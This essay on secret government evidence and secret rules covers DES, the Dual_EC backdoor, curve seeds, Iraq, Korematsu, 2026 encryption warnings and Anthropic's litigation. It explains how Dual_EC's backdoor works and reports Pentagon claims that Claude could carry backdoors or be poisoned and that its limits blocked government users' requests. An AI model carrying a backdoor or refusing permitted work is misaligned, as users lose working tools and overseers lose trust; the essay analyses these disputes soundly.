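A published ban with a classified annex is a fairly shallow secret, and so is the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, because the public knows that the annex and the benchmark exist. The reported pause in encryption research was a much deeper secret until journalists found out about it. Voters' approval can also be narrower than officials would like. Congress openly gave the Commerce Department the power to send is-informed letters, but a law about exports and weapons is weak evidence that voters agreed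 to let officials cut off access to a chatbot.

Mokrosinska observes in an article that most defenders of state secrecy see it as opposed to democratic authority, but argues in *State Secrecy and Democracy* that it can be a legitimate use of that authority. The difference could matter to a company that doubts a rule based on secret evidence. If the government has the authority to make such rules, the company may have a duty to comply despite its doubts. If such rules exceed the government's authority and only an emergency can excuse them, officials owe the company an explanation once the emergency is over.

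### A pathogen and a distrusted company

Suppose government scientists find, in a classified test, that an AI model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. An agency orders the developer to block such guidance before releasing the model. It tells the public only that the model failed a biological safety test.

The case for secret evidence is close to its strongest when a model's answers are themselves instructions for causing an outbreak. Publishing the answers would spread the danger, and conclusive public proof might come only after an outbreak had happened. A reviewer doesn't have to trust the agency, because other cleared scientists can put the same questions to the same model. The developer can do the same if officials show it the test.

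The scientists might still misjudge how much the model helps. If the same person could get just as far with textbooks and search engines, the finding is much less alarming. They need to compare people who use the model with people who don't, perhaps in tasks with a harmless substitute for the pathogen. They could probably publish the size of the difference without publishing any of the answers.

Now suppose an agency bans a company's network equipment because an informant says its executives have agreed to help a foreign intelligence service. Publishing the informant's report might get the informant killed, so the agency again has a good reason for secrecy. But nobody can repeat a conversation the way they can repeat a test. A reviewer can ask whether the informant was in a position to know, has been right before or bears a grudge, and whether other sources agree.

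She may still miss the one fact that would clear the company. For example, the executive named in the report may have been in the hospital on the day of the alleged meeting. The company could prove that easily, but it doesn't know which meeting it needs to deny.

The consequences of waiting are also different. Phone companies can take years to replace network equipment, so the agency could often take a few weeks to question the manufacturer first. It also has more reason to doubt its source, because a competitor could profit from a false accusation. The agency could avoid some of these problems by relying on the manufacturer's exposure to foreign law, as Commerce did with Kaspersky. That may be enough to keep the manufacturer's equipment out of sensitive networks.

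Secret evidence about what a product does therefore deserves more trust than secret evidence about what someone said, if independent people actually repeat the test.

### Why a secret standard is harder to defend

The developer and the manufacturer in these examples at least know what they have to do, which they might not under a secret standard. Goitein quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that a government that fails to publish its rules has failed to make law at all. Fuller knew that most people never read the law, but he thought laws were worth publishing even if "one man in a hundred" read them, because readers can criticize a bad rule and notice when officials ignore it.

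Goitein draws on law professor Dakota Rudesill's distinction between "secret law" and "secret fact". Law usually lasts longer than a single government action and applies to more cases, so a mistake in it does more damage. She also cites law professor Heidi Kitrosser's constitutional argument that officials may sometimes carry out the law in secret but must be able to trace their actions to a law the public knows.

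Goitein counts as law any government statement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. The classified AI threshold would meet that definition if the scheme became mandatory. Such secret law has precedents. Rudesill found 124 provisions, in 68 statutes passed since 1977, that purport to give classified text the force of law.

Goitein argues that rules binding only government officials still affect everyone else's rights and interests, so she rejects the claim that only those who must obey a rule need to know it. The same objection applies to standards for nuclear plants, because people who live nearby have a stake in the numbers that only the operators may read.

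A better argument for a secret standard is that people who know it could get around it. Manes replies that this would justify hiding almost any rule. Nearly every American police department publishes its policy on the use of force, even though a criminal might learn something from it. Manes would require at least that knowing the rule helps people evade it, and that evasion would defeat the rule's purpose instead of making enforcement a little harder. Keeping the questions in an AI test secret could meet those conditions, but withholding a general description of the threshold probably would not.

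Manes judges a secret rule by how much it affects the public, how far it departs from what people would expect from published law, how much detail officials have released, how long the secrecy will last, and how widely the secret is shared within the government. The AI threshold does badly on the first three. It could delay products that millions of people use, and nobody could work out the threshold from the order, which reveals little more than its concern with cyber capability. The threshold may also stay secret for years. In its favor, several agencies helped set it, and the public knows it exists.

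Keeping evidence secret can also make the standard secret in practice. Suppose a statute bans products that pose an "unacceptable risk", and the agency explains what that means only in classified files. The public then can't tell why the agency banned one product or what it would accept in another. To avoid this, the agency has to publish a test that an outsider could apply, like the passing mark of 60 hacking exercises in the invented rule, and keep secret only its evidence that the test is needed.

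## When secret findings proved right, wrong or misused

Outsiders can rarely check a secret finding while officials are relying on it, but sometimes they can years later, after a leak, a lawsuit or a discovery in an archive. Several such cases involve encryption. The US government publishes encryption standards that its agencies must use, and banks, phone makers and websites often adopt them too. The NSA advises on these standards but is also responsible for breaking foreign codes, so people have wondered for fifty years whether its secret advice makes the standards stronger or weaker.

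### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) began looking for a way to encrypt unclassified government data. IBM submitted the winning design, and the NSA evaluated it. The bureau published the design for comment in 1975 and made it a federal standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977.

Outside experts worried about DES's S-boxes and the length of its key. The S-boxes are eight tables of numbers that DES uses to scramble data, and badly chosen numbers would make it easy to break. The tables were public, but IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain how the designers had picked the numbers. The key was only 56 bits long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that an agency with $20 million could build a machine to try every possible key in about a day. Some critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher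 that only it could break.

The Senate Intelligence Committee published an unclassified summary of its investigation in April 1978. It concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The committee did not explain the numbers in the S-boxes, so suspicious readers could only decide whether to trust the senators.

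In 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how the differences carry through the cipher. The technique broke several other ciphers, but the Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted it surprisingly well, and even small changes to its tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained that his team had known about the technique in 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM kept the technique secret at the NSA's request because it would work against many other ciphers.

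The critics were therefore wrong about the tables, which the NSA had a good reason not to discuss, but they were right about the key. According to an internal NSA history declassified decades later, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM started from 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find by trial and error than a 64-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

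Judged against this evidence, the Senate summary is fairly accurate. The committee correctly described the NSA's help with the tables and acknowledged the agency's influence on the key, but the word "convinced" understates the bargaining over how weak the key should be.

### The Dual_EC random number generator

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which relies on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points on which it's easy to multiply a point by a secret number, but practically impossible to recover the number from the result.

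The standard lists two points on the curve, P and Q. Each time a program needs random data, the generator uses them as follows:

1. It multiplies P by its current secret number and takes a new number, *r*, from the result.
2. It multiplies Q by *r* and outputs most of the digits of the result as random data.
3. It multiplies P by *r* to get its next secret number.

Someone who knows a number *e* such that P = *e*Q can take one output, guess its few missing digits (about 65,000 possibilities) and recover the point *r*Q. Multiplying *r*Q by *e* gives *r*P, which contains the generator's next secret number. She can then predict everything the generator will produce, including other people's encryption keys. Whoever created Q could easily have created it from such a number, and NIST published no explanation of where Q came from.

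Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this in a short conference talk in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of planting a backdoor. But the generator was also much slower than the alternatives, and its output was slightly uneven, so it was hard to see why anyone would choose it. NIST nevertheless left it in the standard.

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, drawing on Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA had written the standard for the Dual_EC random number generator and engineered the generator's weakness. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC. It dropped the generator from a draft revision in 2014 and finalized the removal in 2015. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

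According to emails that NIST later released, one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contractor working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing Q, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly.

The NSA has never publicly admitted to a backdoor, and nobody outside the agency has shown that it holds the number *e*. Most cryptographers still think the evidence of one is strong enough. The mathematical consultant Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the backdoor as fact.

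The Dual_EC generator also created a risk that the NSA may not have intended. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Juniper had used the generator with its own version of the point Q, and an intruder had replaced that point with another. The intruder could decrypt customers' traffic with the matching secret number.

The secret took seven years to come out. After the first year, in 2007, a specific public warning gave NIST good reason to remove the generator, even without knowing anything about the NSA's motives.

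### Where the curve seeds came from

After Dual_EC, people looked harder at other numbers the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which now helps secure much of the web. The designers had made each curve by putting a "seed", an arbitrary string of 160 bits, through a scrambling function. This was supposed to stop anyone from picking a weak curve on purpose. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA had provided the seeds without explanation. If the agency knew of a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, it could have tried seeds until it found a weak curve.

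The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds in 1997 from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words. When a researcher requested the source material under the Freedom of Information Act, NIST replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, offered a bounty for the original wording.

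Researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty for the NIST elliptic curve seeds in October 2026, with the help of the company's Claude model. The story that the seeds came from a joke was a false memory. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda rewrote the method in his own code to verify it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

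This makes a planted weakness much less plausible. Someone free to choose any seed has 2<sup>160</sup> options, but a two-year period offers only about 63 million starting times, one for each second. The NSA could have hidden a weakness this way only if it were fairly common among curves, and outside mathematicians would then have had a better chance of noticing it. The method yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, though, and Valsorda couldn't find the rule that eliminated the others.

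The NSA was apparently innocent, but nobody showed this for 26 years. It could have avoided the suspicion by writing down how it made the seeds and publishing that with the curves. An innocent origin also doesn't guarantee that a curve is strong, which became important within two months.

### The Iraq estimate and its public version

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Three days later the government published a shorter white paper on the same subject, and within about a week Congress voted to authorize war. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a July 2004 report and found that the white paper left out much of the doubt expressed in the classified estimate.

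| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main conclusions | Often began with "we judge" or "we assess" | Stated many of them as facts |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Analysts had "little specific information" about it | Gave a likely size without this warning |
| Nuclear program | The State Department's analysts saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get a bomb | Attributed the finding to "most analysts" and left out the objection |
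| Aluminum tubes, supposedly for enriching uranium | The Energy and State departments thought they were probably for something else | Mentioned that "some" disagreed but not who |
| Drones | Air Force analysts doubted that their main purpose was to spread chemical or biological agents | Left out the objection |
| Attack on the United States | Low confidence about whether Saddam Hussein would attempt a secret one | Gave no confidence level and mentioned a potential biological attack on the US homeland |

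The missing names matter a lot in the case of the tubes, because the Energy Department employs the government's experts on uranium centrifuges. A reader who knew that those experts were among the doubters would have taken the objection more seriously than one who read only that "some" specialists disagreed.

The White House declassified the main judgments in July 2003, after soldiers had invaded Iraq and failed to find the weapons. In October 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for them, reported that Iraq had no significant chemical stockpile and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Outsiders learned the truth in about two years, far faster than in most such cases, but only because the United States had occupied the country and could search it.

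The estimate would still have been wrong if all its caveats had been published. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and he later admitted making the story up.

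Members of Congress could have read the longer document before they voted, but according to later press reports, no more than six senators read past its summary. Those who did could see which agencies disagreed and why.

### Korematsu and the reports the Court did not see

In the case of the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans, officials made an alarming public claim and kept back the reports that contradicted it.

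In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude people from military areas. General John DeWitt, the commander on the West Coast, used this power to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens. The government held most of them in camps. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, refused to leave, and a federal court convicted him.

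In December 1944, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in an area from which the military had excluded Japanese Americans. The majority accepted the military's judgment that some Japanese Americans were disloyal and that there was no time to find out which. General John DeWitt, who ordered the exclusion, had defended it in a report that the War Department released earlier that year, citing illegal radio transmissions and signal lights on the coast.

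Several parts of the government had reason to think he was wrong. The FCC, which tracked radio signals during the war, had investigated reports of illegal transmitters and found nothing to support his claim. The FBI had no evidence of such signaling either. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had studied Japanese American communities, had reported in early 1942 that only about 3 percent of their members might be dangerous. Ringle wrote that officials already knew the most dangerous by name and recommended judging people individually.

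Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, drafted a footnote to warn the Supreme Court that the department had information contradicting DeWitt on the radio signals. Their superiors rewrote it so vaguely that the justices could hardly have guessed what it meant.

The War Department had also altered DeWitt's report. In the first version, he had argued that nobody could tell loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans, however long they took. This undercut the government's argument that there was too little time to do so, so officials had him change the passage and destroyed copies of the original.

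In the early 1980s the legal historian Peter Irons found the lawyers' memos, and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had been held in the camps as a teenager, found a surviving copy of the first version in the National Archives. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, almost 39 years after the Supreme Court's ruling. The Justice Department publicly acknowledged its lawyers' misconduct in 2011.

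To solve this problem, the Supreme Court would have needed both DeWitt's secret file and the reports of officials who disagreed. A judge who sees only the reports that support the government may become more confident and still be wrong.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

The latest case is still largely secret. It's also easy to confuse with research that Anthropic had published two days before the first warning.

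Much of today's encryption would fail against a large quantum computer, so governments want everyone to switch to "post-quantum" methods. Two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattices, including a theoretical quantum attack on some related problems. Outside cryptographers judged that these results don't threaten encryption in use. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and said on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

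The secret findings concern older methods that people still use. On December 2 the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" that weaken some of these methods. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch immediately. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". None of the agencies named an algorithm or a company.

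Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". They don't affect the post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they did not name the algorithms. (They also didn't mention the NSA's reported request to pause such research.)

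The best outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who told reporters that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and didn't think criminals could exploit it.

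That remark suggests an attack would be expensive, which would reconcile the two American statements. A government could afford to read a few valuable messages, but ordinary customers' bank details would stay safe.

#### Which deadlines moved

Officials told everyone to hurry, but few of them changed a date.

| Who must switch | Earlier deadline | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems sooner |
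| Users of NIST's older standards | NIST's existing schedule for retiring them | NIST promised a faster schedule but gave no dates |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Unchanged |
| US federal agencies | 2030, moved up from 2035 by an executive order earlier in the year | No new date announced |
| Buyers of new US national security systems | January 1, 2027 | No new date announced |

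*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google had also set itself a 2029 deadline before the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI know the most about the findings, so their decision to move their deadlines up by years is probably better evidence of how serious the weaknesses are than any press release. But AI companies are also unusually attractive targets for foreign spies, and they can update their systems more easily than an electric utility can replace equipment in the field.

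#### What outsiders could work out

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred the missing names from the NSA's technical instructions. The agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That implicates P-256 and another popular family of 256-bit curves, but not RSA, an older method that doesn't use curves. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also noticed that the NSA now accepts a widely available combination of old and new encryption that it used to advise against, which suggests that the agency is in a hurry.

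Ryan Hurst, a security engineer who respects Valsorda's judgment, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so the new list would probably look the same if nobody had found anything. He's right that the list can't show whether anyone had.

Other evidence has since strengthened Valsorda's theory. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean only that an attack takes less computation than it should. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other hints, some of which conflict. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the matter and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. According to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic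 attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that RSA was not affected.

The difference matters to an engineer who can't install post-quantum encryption yet. If only 256-bit curves are weak, she can switch to RSA for now, as the NSA's advice allows. If Prince is right, switching would be wasted work.

The vague warnings also caused confusion. Otto's report mistakenly connected the NSA's announcement with the lattice papers, which the NCSC corrected the next day. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit curve, fell to a two-year low. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they spoke before Anthropic and OpenAI came forward.

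Outsiders also wanted to know whether the NSA had found the weakness first. Wang suspects the agency had known since at least 2015, when it left P-256 out of a new list of methods approved for information up to top secret. DES is a precedent, since its designers knew about differential cryptanalysis 16 years before the public did. But the NSA could have preferred larger curves out of caution, and Whitehouse called the discovery new, although he may only have meant new to Britain. Soghoian thinks only people with access to classified information can answer the question.

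By December 8, an outsider could be confident that two companies had found real weaknesses, because the companies and two governments agreed that they had. She could reasonably guess that the weaknesses affected 256-bit curves, but she didn't know what resources an attack would require.

If the attack is cheap enough to run, outsiders could create a public key and the companies could recover the matching private key, proving that the attack works without revealing how. This would confirm which algorithm is weak, so it would be best done after important systems have switched away from it. If the attack is too expensive to run, independent cryptographers would have to check the reasoning in private, as Britain's cryptographers may have done.

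### How much a handful of known cases can prove

| Case | Was the official position sound? | How the truth came out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES tables | Yes | Academics rediscovered the attack, and a designer explained | 19 years |
| DES key length | Only for a while | A cheap machine broke it, and the NSA declassified its history | 21 years to the machine |
| Dual_EC | No | Snowden's leak | 7 years |
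| Curve seeds | Apparently yes | Researchers reconstructed them with AI | 26 years |
| Iraq's weapons | No | Invasion, declassification and a Senate inquiry | About 2 years |
| Japanese American exclusion | No | Historians searched the archives | Almost 39 years |
| December 2026 findings | Britain confirms the discovery, but details are secret | Not yet out | Unknown |

Secret findings were wrong in about half the rows of the table, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often they are wrong in general. These cases are known because somebody leaked, sued, searched an archive or broke a cipher, and people do these things more often when they suspect wrongdoing. An accurate secret warning that stopped a sabotage plot might leave nothing for a historian to investigate, and the agency might still be protecting its source. Officials can also choose to declassify their successes, which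 biases the record the other way. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

The cases are also unevenly spread by subject. Most concern encryption because published mathematics, unlike a private conversation, stays available for anyone to test. None is a ban on a commercial product, like those on Kaspersky's software or foreign drones, so the cases give only indirect evidence about how reliable the assessments behind such bans are.

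These cases are better evidence of how secret findings go wrong. In the three clearest failures, there were good reasons for doubt at the time. Naval intelligence and the FCC had contradicted DeWitt, several agencies had disputed parts of the Iraq estimate, and two Microsoft researchers had explained the flaw in Dual_EC at a public conference. An independent reviewer with access to everything the government had could have found these objections before anyone leaked a document. The reviewer might not have corrected the Iraq estimate, because most of the agencies shared its central mistake, but could have stopped officials from publishing it without the agencies' objections.

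Secrecy did harm even in the two cases where the NSA was right. Suspicion about the DES tables lasted for almost two decades, and suspicion about the seeds lasted longer, because nobody could produce an explanation. The December findings could also remain under suspicion if the people involved don't keep good records. If someone independent held a dated copy of each company's findings, a later reviewer could check who knew what, and when, without relying on anyone's memory.

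## Whether courts will hear a challenge and how closely they look

Courts can make the government produce the file behind a rule, and can strike down the rule if the file doesn't support it. But Congress has barred them from hearing some disputes, and even a person with a real grievance may struggle to prove that a rule harmed her. When judges do hear challenges to rules based on secret evidence, they differ widely in how much of the government's account they accept on trust.

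### What the export control laws leave open

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts officials' work under it from notice and comment and from ordinary judicial review. A company that is put on the Entity List or receives an is-informed letter therefore can't ask a court whether officials acted arbitrarily or ignored contrary evidence. Commerce must offer a hearing before it fines a company for breaking an export rule, but few executives would break a rule and risk prosecution to get that hearing.

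The Arms Export Control Act has a narrower bar, which stops courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the Munitions List. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that courts can't review a decision to take an item off the list either, in a case several states had brought over computer files for 3D-printed guns.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite both laws. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, brought a constitutional claim in the 1990s after the State Department treated his encryption program as a munition. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its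 rules before the rehearing. An AI developer could make the same argument about model weights, though it is harder to argue that billions of numbers nobody can read are speech.

A company can also argue that officials went beyond their legal powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. These claims rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in American football. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the 2018 Act didn't let Commerce put it on the Entity List over forced labor. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed to hear the claim but asked only whether Commerce had broken a clear and specific command in the statute. It concluded that the company would probably lose.

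Legion, the customer that sued over Anthropic's Fable model, would have faced this standard. Commerce had advised companies for years that using software over the internet wasn't an export, and under ordinary review a judge could have demanded an explanation for the change. Under this standard, contradicting old advice isn't enough, because it doesn't in itself violate a statute. Legion's other argument, that Fable was "informational material", fit the standard better, because the 2018 Act forbids Commerce to control most such material. A federal judge had accepted a similar argument in September 2020, when he blocked the first Trump administration's ban on new downloads of TikTok. That ban relied on an emergency-powers law that doesn't bar courts from hearing ordinary claims. Executive Order 13873 relies on the same law, so a company restricted under that order, such as Kaspersky, can get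 into court more easily than one on the Entity List.

### Proving harm from a secret or voluntary scheme

A plaintiff in federal court must show that she has suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would help. Secrecy can hide the facts she needs to show this. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government would intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they couldn't sue, because they didn't know whom the government was targeting and so couldn't show that interception was "certainly impending". It also held that the money they had spent to avoid interception didn't count as an injury.

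A developer that holds back a model because it might exceed a secret threshold has a similar problem. The government could argue that the delay was the developer's own choice. If the rule were mandatory, the developer would do better to ask the NSA first whether the model was covered. If the NSA said it was, the developer's injury would no longer be speculative.

Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, which is a further obstacle to a court challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review only final decisions, meaning the agency has made up its mind and legal consequences follow. Advice that a company is free to ignore usually has no such consequences.

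Judges can find coercion even when compliance is formally voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unfit for young people, along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were legally free to keep selling the books, but the Supreme Court held that this was censorship because in practice people don't ignore threats from officials. In 2024, the Court applied the same principle when it unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to drop the group.

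This principle is harder for outsiders to use than for the company under pressure. Also in 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a suit by two states and several social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of posts, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and the plaintiffs couldn't trace particular removals to the government. Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 had better evidence, since OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. A cryptographer whose project stopped this fall would have to start from press reports that cite unnamed sources. All three of these cases concerned speech, so a company that delays a product for other reasons may need a different constitutional claim.

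Officials can sometimes end a lawsuit by withdrawing the order, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did a week after Legion sued. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and argued that he had nothing left to sue about. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Legion could likewise argue that the government hasn't shown it won't send another export letter, but a small company whose access has returned may not want to pay to continue the lawsuit.

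### The travel ban and TikTok

In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry to the United States by citizens of eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. He said he was following a worldwide review in which the Department of Homeland Security had assessed how well each country shared information about travelers. Hawaii and other challengers argued that the real motive was hostility to Muslims, citing Trump's campaign statements. The government refused to release the department's report. Outsiders learned only its length, 17 pages, from another lawsuit.

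The Supreme Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that immigration law gives the president broad discretion over whom to exclude, and that the 12-page public proclamation explained the decision in more detail than earlier presidents had offered. He asked only whether the policy could reasonably be understood to have a justification other than religious hostility, which he could answer without the report. He also dismissed the argument about the report's length because a page count reveals little about its contents.

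Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought 17 pages was suspiciously short for a study of nearly every country in the world. She compared the case with *Korematsu*, in which the government had also kept its intelligence agencies' views from the public. Roberts rejected the comparison and wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". But his test wouldn't have exposed the missing reports in that case either, because a judge applying it decides only whether the government's stated reason is plausible and doesn't need to find out whether the government's own experts disagree with it.

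In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit. The government defended it partly with classified filings that TikTok's lawyers couldn't read, and TikTok asked the court to exclude the filings or appoint an independent expert to examine them. In December 2024 the judges upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* without relying on the classified material, so they didn't have to rule on that request.

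The Supreme Court unanimously affirmed the ruling in January 2025, and it too relied only on the public record. It found one of the government's two main arguments sufficient, that TikTok collected data on about 170 million Americans and Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand that data over. The other argument was that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw, but officials had admitted in the D.C. Circuit that they had no specific intelligence that China had done so on the American platform.

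Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had declined to consider the secret filings. He said that using secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" because the government must normally show people the evidence against them so that they can prove it wrong. He allowed that there might be special cases. No other justice joined him, so his remarks don't bind lower courts.

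TikTok still lost. The justices gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do, and a company can't easily disprove a prediction. But they had to write an opinion that worked without the classified filings, and anyone can check whether it does. The government could offer them that choice because its strongest evidence was about what the app collects and what Chinese law allows, much like the evidence against Kaspersky. An agency whose whole case depends on one informant couldn't do the same. (Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after taking office, so the threat that the justices had accepted as serious evidently didn't seem urgent to the new administration.)

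### Two rulings on Anthropic

In August and September 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute began because the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

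Judge Rita Lin described what happened next in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the label on social media and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. About an hour before that announcement, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

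Hegseth then formally applied the label under two statutes. Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
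| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 | Judges ruled for the Pentagon, 2 to 1, on September 25 |

#### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

The government's whole rationale in the California case was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do any of this.

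Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They said that the company hands each model over to the Pentagon or a contractor and can't see, alter or shut it down afterwards. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael repeated his warning about interference during operations, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern" and that they now feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version. The Northern District of California ruling points out that many software suppliers could slip something harmful into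 an update. Only the Pentagon's lack of trust set Anthropic apart, and Lin concluded that this came mainly from the company's public criticism.

She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model.

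In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found enough evidence without assuming that Anthropic could interfere with a model after deployment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company openly builds limits into Claude, and that these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would "perform as needed".

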